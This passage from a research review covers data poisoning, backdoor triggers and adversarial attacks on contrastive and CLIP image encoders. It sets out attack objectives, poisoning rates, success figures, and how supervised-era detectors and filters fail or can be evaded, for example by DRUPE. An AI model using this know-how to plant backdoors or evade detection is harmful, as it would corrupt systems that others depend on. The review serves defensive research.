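In the other paper that Li and colleagues cite, *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested robustness without an adversary. They applied one fixed distortion to a whole dataset, for example by darkening every image or by cutting every image into patches and shuffling them in the same order. Contrastive encoders usually lost less accuracy than supervised ones when the downstream images were distorted, but they lost more when the pretraining images were distorted.

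The second result is closer to poisoning, and it suggests the opposite. Zhong and colleagues suspected that shuffling patches interferes with random cropping, because a crop of a shuffled picture no longer shows one connected part of the scene. When they applied the augmentations before the distortion, the contrastive encoders recovered much of the lost accuracy.

### Poison that makes the training task too easy

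*Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (Hao He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) filled one of the gaps that Jia and colleagues had listed in 2021. It presented Contrastive Poisoning, an attack that uses poisoned pretraining data to lower the accuracy of classifiers built on the encoder.

Earlier indiscriminate attacks on supervised learning add faint noise to the training images, with a similar pattern for all images of one class. A classifier can then predict the label from the noise alone, so it learns little about what the images show and fails on clean ones. Contrastive learning has no labels to predict, and noise that identifies a class does little to help it match two views of one image. One attack, Unlearnable Examples, reduced a supervised classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 19.9%, but SimCLR still reached 91.3%, almost the same as on clean data. Another, Adversarial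 Poisoning, reduced the supervised classifier to 8.7% and SimCLR to 81.5%. Someone with a dataset poisoned in this way could therefore pretrain an encoder without labels and use the labels only for a linear probe.

Contrastive Poisoning goes after the matching task instead. The adversary trains an encoder f_θ of their own and adjusts the noise δ at the same time, so that both reduce the contrastive loss:

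$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\,\{x_i+\delta_i\}\big), \qquad |\delta_i| \le \tfrac{8}{255}\ \text{for every pixel}$$

The adversary creates the shortcut by making the loss smaller. If two views of an image share noise that is easy to recognise, the encoder can match them without learning anything about the picture, much as it could match crops by their colours in Chen and colleagues' experiments with SimCLR. Hao He and colleagues found that their poisoned encoder gave two views of a poisoned image nearly identical embeddings, with a cosine distance close to 0, while the distance for clean images could be as large as 1. In the earlier example with two negatives at a similarity of 0.1 and τ = 0.5, the loss is about 0.29 when the positive similarity is 1 and about 1.24 when it is 0. The developer would see a low training loss and have no reason to think that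 the encoder had failed.

The noise has to work even after images are cropped and recoloured, so the adversary applies random augmentations while optimising it. MoCo and BYOL also have a slow-moving second encoder, which the adversary must take into account. When Hao He and colleagues ignored its effect on the noise, BYOL still reached 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 59.6% when they included it.

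They tested different noise for each image and the same noise for all images of a class. In both cases they altered every training image, and then measured accuracy with a linear probe:

| Dataset and method | Clean data | Random noise | Noise per image | Noise per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 91.8% | 90.4% | 44.9% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo v2 | 91.8% | 90.1% | 55.1% | 61.9% |
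| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 92.2% | 90.7% | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 63.6% | 58.5% | 19.9% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-100, MoCo v2 | 65.2% | 59.8% | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100, BYOL | 65.3% | 61.0% | 41.9% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet100, SimCLR | 69.3% | 67.5% | 48.2% | 55.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack lowered accuracy by 47 percentage points for SimCLR, 37 for MoCo v2 and 35 for BYOL. Hao He and colleagues conclude that a slow-moving second encoder, which MoCo v2 and BYOL both use, gives some protection. The CIFAR-100 results support this only for BYOL, because MoCo v2 lost 43 points there, about as many as SimCLR's 44.

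The damage carried over to other tasks. After poisoned pretraining on CIFAR-10, SimCLR's accuracy on STL-10 fell from 78.2% to 43.1%, even though the linear probe used clean data. The damage did not always carry over to other training methods, as per-image noise made for SimCLR left MoCo v2 with 82.0% accuracy and BYOL with 85.4%. Per-class noise made for BYOL reduced the accuracy of all three methods to between 57% and 62%, but an adversary needs labels to make it. Per-class noise also reduced supervised classifiers to about 10% accuracy, the chance level, so even poison designed for contrastive learning did more harm to supervised learning.

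All of these results assume that the adversary can alter the entire dataset. Hao He and colleagues also poisoned smaller shares of CIFAR-10 and compared the results with simply leaving those images out:

| Share of images altered | Noise per image | Noise per class | Altered images left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.1% | 76.5% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 80.7% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 86.4% | 85.2% |
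| 20% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| 5% | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.5% |

When 90% of the images were altered, per-image noise harmed the encoder much more than leaving those images out. When 20% or fewer were altered, training on them had almost the same effect as discarding them. Per-class noise always did less harm than leaving the images out, so the encoder must still have learned something from them.

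Someone who places images on the web controls far less than 90% of a large scrape, so this attack poorly suits the adversaries in most poisoning research. It better suits someone who owns a whole dataset. Hao He and colleagues give the example of a medical institution that shares pathology slides but wants to stop others from extracting sensitive information from them. Here the "attack" is meant to protect the data from people who train on it without permission.

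### Poisoning the classifier instead of the encoder

An adversary can also poison the labelled data that a user collects for a downstream task, without changing the encoder. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied this attack in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. In their setup, the user trains a linear classifier on the embeddings of a clean encoder that stays fixed. The adversary knows the encoder's weights, the user's training data and the training procedure, and adds images to the training data, each with the label of the ordinary image it was made from.

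Their main method, Gradient Canceling, starts by choosing classifier weights ŵ that perform badly. It then looks for poisoned images that would make training settle on those weights. Training stops changing the weights when the gradient of the loss is zero, so the poison has to cancel the pull of the clean data:

$$\nabla_w\,\ell(\text{clean data};\,\hat w) + \nabla_w\,\ell(\text{poisoned data};\,\hat w) = 0$$

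With only a few poisoned images, each one must have a large effect on training. An adversary who doesn't care what the images look like can easily make them this strong, but they then look like random noise and have pixel values about 100 to 290 times larger than normal, so a basic check of the data would catch them. When Lu and colleagues required the poisoned images to stay close to ordinary ones, the attack lost most of its effect.

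They therefore developed a second attack, feature matching, which first finds embeddings that would ruin the classifier and then searches for ordinary-looking images that produce similar embeddings. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the adversary added 1,500 images to the 50,000 clean ones, which the paper calls a rate of 3%:

| Attack | Encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 | Encoder pretrained on ImageNet |
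|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Gradient Canceling, any appearance | 60.2% | 53.7% |
| Gradient Canceling, close to ordinary images | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| Feature matching | 83.4% | 71.5% |
| Feature matching, abnormal images removed | Not reported | 85.8% |

Most of the 21.5-point loss for feature matching with the ImageNet encoder came from the approximately 12% of poisoned images that had abnormally large pixel values. Removing them cut the loss to 7.2 points. A weaker limit on appearance raised the loss to 33.5 points, which fell to 6.7 when images with such pixel values were removed.

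Lu and colleagues also tested Unlearnable Examples, the supervised attack that had little effect on SimCLR. When the attack altered every training image, a network trained from scratch lost about 75 percentage points of accuracy. Fine-tuning all the weights of a pretrained encoder reduced the loss to between 26 and 29 points, and training only a linear classifier on a fixed encoder reduced it to less than 8. Keeping the encoder fixed probably helps because a linear classifier can only learn from noise that shows up in the embeddings.

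The two kinds of indiscriminate poisoning need very different amounts of data. Contrastive Poisoning needs most of the pretraining set to do more harm than missing images would, but it then damages every classifier built on the encoder. Lu and colleagues' adversary adds only 3% to one user's labelled data, usually a much smaller set, and lowers one classifier's accuracy by 6 or 7 points if the images have to pass a simple check. The backdoors on image encoders described earlier mostly needed between 0.5% and 1% of the pretraining data. An adversary with little data can do much more by planting a hidden trigger than by trying to lower overall accuracy.

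### Changes to inputs after training

Adversarial training normally uses labels to find the most harmful change to an image. Without labels, the program can look for the change that most increases the contrastive loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\,x+\delta\big)$$

The encoder then learns to match views even when an adversary tries to pull their embeddings apart. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, describe several versions. RoCL, CLAE and ACL alter images to raise the contrastive loss, while DeACL pretrains an ordinary encoder, then uses it to teach a second one through adversarial training. According to Çağatan and colleagues, these methods still don't match supervised adversarial training, although one group reached comparable results by varying the strength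 of augmentation during training.

The formula is nearly the reverse of the one in Contrastive Poisoning, which looks for noise that lowers the loss. Adversarial contrastive training also offers some protection against that attack. Hao He and colleagues tested AdvCL, another adversarial contrastive method, on CIFAR-10 and found that it raised SimCLR's accuracy under per-image noise from 44.9% to 79.3%. This contradicts their introduction, where they claim that adversarial training cannot defend against their poison. Their own defence, which disrupts the noise by dropping a quarter of each image's pixels at random and filling them in from the rest, reached 85.6%. They did not report an adaptive attack against either method.

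Most encoders that people download have had no adversarial training. Çağatan and colleagues compared seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one, all using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They used 34 attacks. Some made a separate change for each image, and others applied one change to every image. The table includes two versions of a standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves its change to an image over many small steps:

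| Encoder | Clean accuracy | PGD, size 0.25 | PGD, size 1 | Average over 34 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 42.4% | 1.1% | 40.5% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 39.6% | 0.7% | 38.9% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 42.4% | 1.5% | 37.0% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 42.4% | 1.5% | 36.5% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 35.3% | 0.4% | 34.5% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 25.7% | 0.2% | 34.2% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 26.5% | 0.2% | 32.6% |
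| SimCLR | 68.9% | 26.6% | 0.3% | 32.1% |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders are consistently more robust than the supervised one on ImageNet, but their results support this for only four of the seven they tested. The other three, DINO, SwAV and SimCLR, scored slightly below the supervised encoder on average and well below it against the weaker PGD attack.

The average is also a misleading measure of security because it includes attacks that hardly work, such as a single-pixel change that lowered the supervised encoder's accuracy by only three points. An adversary would pick the attack that works best. With the stronger PGD attack, no encoder got more than 1.5% of the images right, and differences of one percentage point offer no practical protection. The paper gives the attack sizes without a unit. If they are brightness levels out of 255, as is usual, the stronger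 attack changed each pixel by at most an eighth of what Hendrycks and colleagues allowed.

On other classification datasets, all seven self-supervised encoders had a higher average accuracy under attack with a linear probe (32% to 40%) than the supervised encoder (31%). Fine-tuning the encoder narrowed the gap considerably. In image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, all eight models lost about three-quarters or more of their score. In detecting people in photos, the supervised encoder's loss of 79% was in the middle of the range. On COCO, a broader detection dataset, it did worst, losing 67% of its score compared with 50% to 60% for the others.

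The details of how an encoder is trained seem to matter more than whether it learns without labels. The first version of MoCo lost 71% of its accuracy on average, compared with 46% for MoCo v3 and 55% for the supervised encoder. Replacing the ResNet with a transformer made DINO more robust and MoCo v3 less robust. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) also cites evidence that DINO is no safer than supervised training against adversarial examples in classification, although many self-supervised encoders are more robust to ordinary image distortions.

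Sharing encoders creates another risk at test time. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) points out that some attacks on pretrained encoders don't depend on the downstream task. An adversary could download a public encoder, find changes to inputs that disrupt its embeddings, and use them against systems built on it without seeing their classifiers.

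### How much of the belief stands

Contrastive encoders resist poison that relies on labels, and they usually handle ordinary distortions in downstream images better than supervised ones. Adding a self-supervised task to adversarial training can also help. But these results don't show that learning without labels makes an encoder safer in general. An adversary who knows that training matches views can attack the matching, as Contrastive Poisoning does, and an encoder without adversarial training has little defence against a strong attack at test time.

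Li and colleagues suggest that robustness to adversarial examples may conflict with robustness to backdoors. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to ignore small differences between views, which should make small changes to an input less harmful. But it also pulls an image with a trigger towards the target class. Their evidence is indirect. A direct test would plant the same backdoor in contrastive encoders with and without adversarial training and compare the attack success rates.

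## Why do defences made for supervised learning work poorly here?

Researchers had built many backdoor defences for supervised classifiers before the first attacks on contrastive encoders appeared, but some of these defences need labels. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, give the example of confusion training, which mixes the suspect data with clean images that carry random labels. The random labels stop the model from learning ordinary images, and the defender looks for images whose given labels the model still predicts. If the images are unlabelled, the defender has to construct substitute labels. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, object that this limits the defence to a fixed set of classes, while people may use an encoder for any task.

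Other defences need only a training loss or a set of embeddings, and contrastive learning has both. Many rely on one of two regularities in supervised backdoors: the model learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and the embeddings of poisoned examples form a separate cluster. Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether these regularities also hold in contrastive learning. Their main trigger was the frequency pattern from CTRL, added to 1% of the training images, all from the target class.

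### How fast the model learns the poison

A supervised model can learn that a fixed pattern means "dog" much more easily than what dogs look like. Li and colleagues found that the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones for every trigger they tried, and in some cases the poisoned loss dropped to zero within a few epochs. The gap was especially large on CIFAR-100, where clean images are harder to learn.

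With SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo, the loss on poisoned images fell gradually, at about the same pace as on clean images. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100, the loss was slightly lower on poisoned images, but it didn't drop early.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to learn from a poisoned image. In supervised learning, the label connects the trigger with the class, so the model can ignore the dog in the picture. Without a label, the encoder can connect the trigger with the class only through the dog, so it has to learn both from the same image. Learning the dog takes as long as it does for any clean picture.

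Another reason may be that a shortcut that stands out in a supervised model's loss barely shows in SimCLR's, because the negatives keep that loss high even when an image's two views match perfectly. Li and colleagues trained SimCLR with batches of 512 images and a temperature of 0.5, so each view had 1,022 negatives. If all the negatives have a similarity of 0, a clean image whose two views have a similarity of 0.9 has a loss of log(1,028.05/6.05) ≈ 5.14. If the trigger allowed the encoder to match the two views of a poisoned image perfectly, the loss would still be log(1,029.39/7.39) ≈ 4.94. In a supervised model with ten classes, the loss starts at about log 10 ≈ 2.30 and can fall almost to zero once the model has learned the trigger. This can't explain the result for BYOL, which has no negatives and whose loss does reach zero for a perfect match.

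Li and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned encoder and a classifier on 50 clean labelled images per class plus 50 poisoned ones. With labels back in use, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, as it does in supervised learning. However, the encoder already connected the trigger with the target class before fine-tuning, which could also explain the result.

### Whether the poison forms its own cluster

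A supervised model can classify two very different groups of embeddings as "dog", so the loss doesn't force the embeddings of poisoned images to be close to those of clean dogs. In Li and colleagues' plots of supervised embeddings, the poisoned and clean images were clearly separated. A contrastive attack has to place their embeddings close together, because the downstream classifier will learn from clean dogs only.

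To measure this, Li and colleagues defined an entanglement ratio. They pooled equal numbers of images from each class with the same number of poisoned images. For other clean images of the target class, they found the nearest neighbours in this pool. The ratio is the average share of those neighbours that are poisoned. Poisoned images were about as common among the neighbours as images of an unrelated class in supervised models, but much more common in contrastive encoders. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, the ratio was about 31%, roughly the same as the share of neighbours from the target class itself, although poisoned images made up only one of 101 groups in the pool.

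The mixing also develops gradually across the network's layers. Li and colleagues cut off a poisoned SimCLR encoder after different layers and trained a classifier on the output of what remained. Clean accuracy and attack success rate were 64.5% and 15.2% after an early layer, 72.1% and 54.2% after a middle layer, and 83.1% and 86.4% with the full encoder. A defender therefore can't count on finding one layer that handles the trigger separately.

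The poisoned image has to preserve some of the dog, which also explains why a stronger trigger can weaken the attack. Li and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the embeddings of a poisoned image and its clean original, a measure of how much information they share. In supervised learning, strengthening the frequency pattern quickly reduced the mutual information to its minimum, yet the attack kept working. In contrastive learning, the mutual information declined gradually, and the entanglement ratio rose and then fell, much as the attack success rate did.

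### Applying the defences

Anti-Backdoor Learning uses the difference in learning speed. Whenever the loss on an example falls below a threshold, the program pushes it back up. Poisoned examples are supposed to fall so quickly that they still end up with the lowest losses, and the defender isolates a chosen share of the data on that basis. For contrastive learning, Li and colleagues set the threshold in proportion to the largest drop in loss. On CIFAR-10, the method found the following shares of the poisoned images:

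| Share of data isolated | Supervised, frequency pattern | Contrastive, frequency pattern | Supervised, patch | Contrastive, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% | 99.6% | 24.3% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% | 99.8% | 32.2% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% | 99.8% | 43.6% |

With 500 poisoned images among 50,000, isolating 1% of the data caught about 464 of them in the supervised case and 12 in the contrastive one. Isolating 5% in the contrastive case caught 39.6% of the poisoned images with the frequency pattern, compared with the 5% expected from choosing at random. The contrastive loss therefore contains some information about which images are poisoned, but it is a poor filter: about 300 poisoned images remained, and the defender would have discarded some 2,300 clean ones.

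Activation clustering divides the embeddings of each class in two and calculates a silhouette score, which is high when the halves form compact clusters that are far apart. The defender suspects that the class with the highest score is the target. Li and colleagues gave the method the true labels, which a defender with unlabelled data would not have. Even with those labels, the target class of their contrastive attack scored lower than some clean classes, so the defender would have searched the wrong class.

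Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor uses them. In the supervised model, removing about 240 neurons from the last layer of the encoder reduced the attack success rate to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive encoders, success rate and accuracy fell together, and the attack stopped working only after Li and colleagues removed almost all the neurons.

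Three other methods depend on further differences between poisoned and clean inputs:

- SCAn splits each embedding into a part typical of its class and a part due to ordinary variation. It then looks for a class that is better described as a mixture of two groups.
- Neural Cleanse works on the finished classifier. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that sends other images there, and it reports a backdoor if one class needs an unusually small patch. An anomaly index above 2 counts as a detection.
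- STRIP overlays other pictures on an input and measures how much the prediction varies. It flags an input if the prediction hardly changes, since a strong trigger should keep working under the overlay.

The table gives Li and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. The figures for SCAn and STRIP are the shares of poisoned inputs found when the defender accepts false alarms on 1% of clean inputs:

| Defence | Supervised, frequency pattern | Contrastive, frequency pattern | Supervised, patch | Contrastive, patch |
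|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 66.5% | 28.0% | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| STRIP | Not reported | 1.1% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Neural Cleanse, anomaly index | 1.47 | 0.72 | 4.57 | 1.09 |

Li and colleagues also considered backdoor defence via decoupling, a supervised defence that starts with self-supervised learning. It trains an encoder without labels, so that false labels can't affect the encoder. It then trains a classifier on all the labelled data and discards the images on which the classifier has low confidence. Training the encoder without labels offers no protection if the poison was made for contrastive learning. Discarding low-confidence images didn't help either, because the classifier was about as confident on poisoned images as on clean ones.

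### Failures with other causes

Not all of these failures come from contrastive learning. With a patch trigger, SCAn found 63.3% of the poison in the contrastive case and 71.8% in the supervised one, a small difference. The gap was larger at a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5%, 28.4% against 51.5%. The 28.0% detection rate for the frequency pattern was the same at all three false-alarm rates, so accepting more false alarms within that range wouldn't help a defender.

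Neural Cleanse also missed the frequency pattern in the supervised model, where its index of 1.47 was below the threshold of 2, probably because the method searches for a small patch and the pattern covers the whole image. The patch results are better evidence that the learning method matters. Both models trained on the same poisoned images, but the index was 4.57 for the supervised model and only 1.09 for the contrastive one. A stronger backdoor in the supervised model is unlikely to explain this difference, because the patch succeeded only 31.5% of the time there.

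STRIP's results depend heavily on whether the adversary can use false labels. In supervised learning, it detected only 2.4% of patched inputs when the adversary poisoned images of the target class alone, but 30.6% when the adversary patched images of all classes and labelled them falsely. An adversary who poisons unlabelled images has no labels to falsify, so the comparable supervised figure is 2.4%, and most of STRIP's failure doesn't come from contrastive training.

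Pan and colleagues also tested older detectors on both kinds of learning. Their supervised tests used seven attacks on CIFAR-10, and their contrastive test used CTRL on SimCLR with 1% of the data poisoned. The detectors found these shares of the poisoned images:

| Detector | Supervised, average of seven attacks | Supervised, hardest attack | SimCLR with CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 51.9% | 0% | 1.2% |
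| SPECTRE | 68.2% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Activation clustering | 48.9% | 0% | 36.8% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 60.4% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Beatrix | 70.4% | 12.0% | 73.4% |

Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE look for unusual directions in the embeddings, and both found almost nothing in the contrastive encoder. Activation clustering found more than a third of the poison but also flagged 21% of the clean images. Beatrix, which compares how features vary together, worked about as well as it does in supervised learning. Removing the images it flagged cut the CTRL attack's success rate from 81.4% to 16.8%.

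All five detectors had trouble with Narcissus, a supervised attack that adds an optimised trigger to only 25 images and leaves their labels correct. Pan and colleagues explain that the trigger is as strong a sign of the target class as the class's real features. Li and colleagues describe contrastive attacks similarly, saying that the poison also has to fit in with its class. An adversary can thus defeat these detectors in supervised learning by designing the trigger carefully, but contrastive attacks pose a similar difficulty even without such a design.

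Li and colleagues tested Anti-Backdoor Learning, activation clustering, fine-pruning, SCAn, Neural Cleanse and STRIP only on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and mostly with SimCLR and a ResNet-18. They measured learning speed and entanglement on three datasets and three contrastive methods, but only with convolutional networks. They put both of their contrastive triggers on images of the target class. CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment combine two pictures in one image, so their poison might be easier or harder for a detector to separate from clean data. The frequency pattern did no better than chance on MoCo v2 in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, so it is unclear how far defence tests with this trigger apply to newer training methods.

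### Entangled but still detectable

Later work largely supports Li and colleagues on learning speed. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested Anti-Backdoor Learning on CLIP models trained on Conceptual Captions. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a poisoned pair gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The method's AUC ranged from 24% to 65% across ten kinds of poison and two image encoders. Huang and colleagues suggest that the randomly chosen negatives make the loss too noisy. But noise alone would bring the AUC close to 50%, and it was only 28% for a patch with a ResNet-50. In that case the poisoned pairs must have tended to have higher losses than clean ones, whereas the method relies on them having lower losses. The method did better in an earlier test by Bansal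 and colleagues when the poison had false captions, so the result may depend on the trigger, the amount of poison or the training settings.

The evidence on clusters is less favourable to Li and colleagues' argument. In their own SimCLR encoder, images with the trigger were much closer together than the images of any clean class, and they proposed a filter based on this. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* also reports that images with the trigger form a dense group, whatever they originally showed.

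A simplified example shows how poison can be both entangled and easy to separate. Suppose the embedding of each clean dog is the average dog plus a random deviation of length 1. In a space with many dimensions, random deviations are nearly at right angles to each other, so two clean dogs are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Suppose the poisoned images also deviate randomly from the average dog, but only by a length of 0.2. A clean dog is then about √(1 + 0.04) ≈ 1.02 from a poisoned image, closer than it is to any other clean dog. All its nearest neighbours could be poisoned, which would give an entanglement ratio of 100%. But two poisoned images are only about 0.28 apart, so a search for unusually dense groups would find them easily.

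The entanglement ratio misses this because it measures the neighbours of clean images, not those of poisoned ones. The example may also explain why activation clustering failed. That method looks for a second cluster with a different centre, but a dense group in the middle of its class has roughly the same centre as the class.

Huang and colleagues found that poisoned pairs stood out clearly in CLIP as well. They measured how far each image's embedding was from its nearest neighbours in a random batch of 1,024 pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, if a batch contains a poisoned pair, the chance that the other 1,023 pairs are all clean is 0.9999¹⁰²³, or about 90%. The other poisoned images, which form a dense group with it, are then missing from the batch, so the poisoned image appears far from everything else. With a ResNet-50, three measures of this kind had an AUC of at least 96.7% for every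 attack.

Most of those attacks used false captions, so the poisoned images didn't need to resemble the target class. The version with true captions is closer to Li and colleagues' setting. That attack succeeded 95% of the time, and the AUC was still about 97%. With a ViT-B/16 transformer, the AUC fell to around 70%, but the attack succeeded only 19% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also tried Cognitive Distillation, a supervised defence that searches for the smallest part of an image that produces the same output as the whole image. If the trigger alone is enough, that part is very small. With the ResNet-50, the AUC was at least 95% for every attack except the one with true captions, where it was 49%. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation, because the model can't rely on the trigger alone when poisoned images keep their real content and varied captions. With the ViT-B/16, the method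 was unreliable even against false captions, and its AUC for a patch was 8%.

Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, go further and claim that any clustering algorithm could easily detect the embeddings produced by CTRL. They support this with plots that reduce the embeddings to their main directions of variation. But they describe CTRL as training the encoder and the classifier together, whereas the original attack only contributes images to the training data. Their plots may therefore not show the same kind of encoder that Li and colleagues tested.

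An adversary who controls the training can make the poison harder to separate from clean data. DRUPE, an attack by Hou and colleagues, does this by limiting the distance between the distributions of triggered and clean embeddings. In their plots, its triggered images blend in better than those of earlier attacks. DRUPE also evades DECREE, which detects poisoned encoders by looking for concentrated groups of embeddings.

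## Which defences have been made for pretrained encoders, and what do they assume?

A developer who trains an encoder can filter the data first, but someone who downloads the finished encoder can only inspect it, repair it or check how it handles each new image. The defences below therefore differ in what they require of the defender. This section omits fine-tuning methods made for CLIP, such as CleanCLIP, because they mostly depend on captions.

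| Defence | When it acts | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch | Before the final training run | The training data, and preferably 10,000 clean images |
| Density filter | Before the final training run | The training data, and enough computing power to train twice |
| Distillation | After pretraining | A small set of clean unlabelled images |
| DECREE and SSL-Cleanse | After pretraining | The finished encoder |
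| Data-free pruning | After pretraining | The encoder's weights, and a way to measure its accuracy |
| DEFUSE | On each new image | The encoder's embeddings, an image generator and a trusted encoder |
| Platonic Representation Defense | On each new image | The encoder's embeddings and at least one trusted encoder |

### Filtering the training data

PatchSearch comes from Tejankar and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on SSL-Backdoor. It groups training images by their embeddings and uses the groups as substitute labels, so that the defender can apply supervised learning methods. It assumes the trigger is a visible coloured patch. In an optional second step, the defender uses 10,000 clean images to train a classifier that recognises poisoned ones.

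The designers of *DEFUSE* tested PatchSearch on data with 1% poison and let it remove at most 10% of the images:

| Attack | Success rate without a filter | Poison found | Success rate afterwards | Poison found with the classifier | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 51.2% | 23.1% | 58.1% | 98.3% | 0.9% |
| BadEncoder | 84.1% | 27.9% | 91.0% | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Backdoor on CLIP | 95.2% | 11.5% | 87.0% | 26.9% | 93.0% |
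| BadCLIP | 88.9% | 8.7% | 85.2% | 17.8% | 76.2% |

Removing 10% of the images at random would find about 10% of the poison, so PatchSearch alone was little better than guessing on the two image–text attacks. On the other two attacks, nearly all the improvement came from the classifier, which requires 10,000 images known to be clean. These figures come from a paper on a rival defence. The rows for BadEncoder and BadCLIP also have limited practical relevance, because an attacker who controls the training is unlikely to filter their own data.

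The density filter of Li and colleagues looks for the unusually tight group that poisoned images form. That such a group can lie inside the target class follows from the simplified model behind CTRL, in which a poisoned image's embedding is (1 − α) parts clean image and α parts trigger. The trigger's part is the same in every poisoned image, so it cancels when we subtract one embedding from another:

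$$\lVert f(x_{1*}) - f(x_{2*})\rVert = (1-\alpha)\,\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2)\rVert$$

At α = 0.5, the embeddings of two poisoned dog images are half as far apart as those of the clean images they were made from. The embeddings of all the poisoned images move closer to the trigger's own embedding, which a successful attack has already moved towards the target class. In Li and colleagues' SimCLR encoder, the average distance on a normalised scale was 0.0 between images with the trigger and at least 0.56 within every clean class.

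To use the filter, the defender trains an encoder on the suspect data, computes all the embeddings, removes the densest groups and trains again. Li and colleagues found the groups with DBSCAN, a standard clustering program with two settings: how close two images must be to count as neighbours, and how many images it takes to form a group. They kept the first setting fixed and varied the second. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the results were:

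| Poisoned images | Minimum group size | Poison removed | Clean images removed | Poisoned images left | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% (about 5,000) | 17 | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 500 | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% (about 200) | 100 | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 2,500 | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% (about 4,700) | 30 | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 2,500 | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% (about 190) | 55 | 59.8% | 78.1% |

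With 500 poisoned images and no filter, the attack succeeded about 98% of the time. The looser setting lowered the success rate to near the 10% expected from guessing, but it discarded ten clean images for every poisoned one. The stricter setting kept nearly all the clean images but left a working backdoor. In the last row, the filter found 98% of the poisoned images, but the 55 it missed, about 0.1% of the remaining data, were enough for a success rate of 59.8%.

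OPTICS, another clustering algorithm, removed 99.6% of the poison and no clean images at the 1% poisoning rate, but it took an hour and a half, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN. Li and colleagues report this result for only one attack on one small dataset, and their main experiments with the filter include no adaptive attack. An adversary could, for example, divide the poison among several triggers to keep each group small, though each trigger would then have fewer poisoned examples.

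### When poison is very rare

The share of removed images that are really poisoned depends on the poisoning rate r as well as on the filter:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\text{TPR}}{r\,\text{TPR} + (1-r)\,\text{FPR}}$$

TPR is the share of poisoned images the filter removes, and FPR is the share of clean images it removes. In the stricter setting with 500 poisoned images, r is 0.01 and precision is about 67%.

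Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack uses three poisoned examples among 3 million. At the same false positive rate of 0.4%, the filter would remove about 12,000 clean images and at most three poisoned ones, a precision of no more than 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

A developer might accept losing 12,000 images out of 3 million, since that would hardly hurt the encoder. But the list of removed images would be almost useless for finding out whether anyone had attacked the dataset, because a person would have to check thousands of them to find one poisoned example.

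The density filter would probably miss the three examples, because they are too few to form the minimum group of 30. If the developer lowered the minimum to three, the filter would also flag every small set of near-identical pictures, and such sets are common on the web. A backdoor with 300 examples is large enough to detect. But if the filter again found 80% of them, 60 would remain, not far below the 75 that gave Bansal and colleagues' attack on CLIP a 95% success rate. These calculations use rates from CIFAR-10, and natural images on the web may form many more dense groups.

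### Repairing or inspecting a finished encoder

Saha and colleagues proposed distillation as a defence in the paper that introduced SSL-Backdoor. The defender trains a new encoder, the student, to imitate the poisoned one, the teacher, on a small set of clean images. These images don't contain the trigger, so the student should not learn the teacher's response to it.

In supervised distillation, the student copies the teacher's class probabilities, which an encoder doesn't have. Saha and colleagues used a method called CompRess, which replaces the classes with a random set of anchor images. For each training image, it turns the similarities to the n anchors into probabilities that sum to one. If p is the teacher's list of probabilities and q the student's, training minimises

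$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

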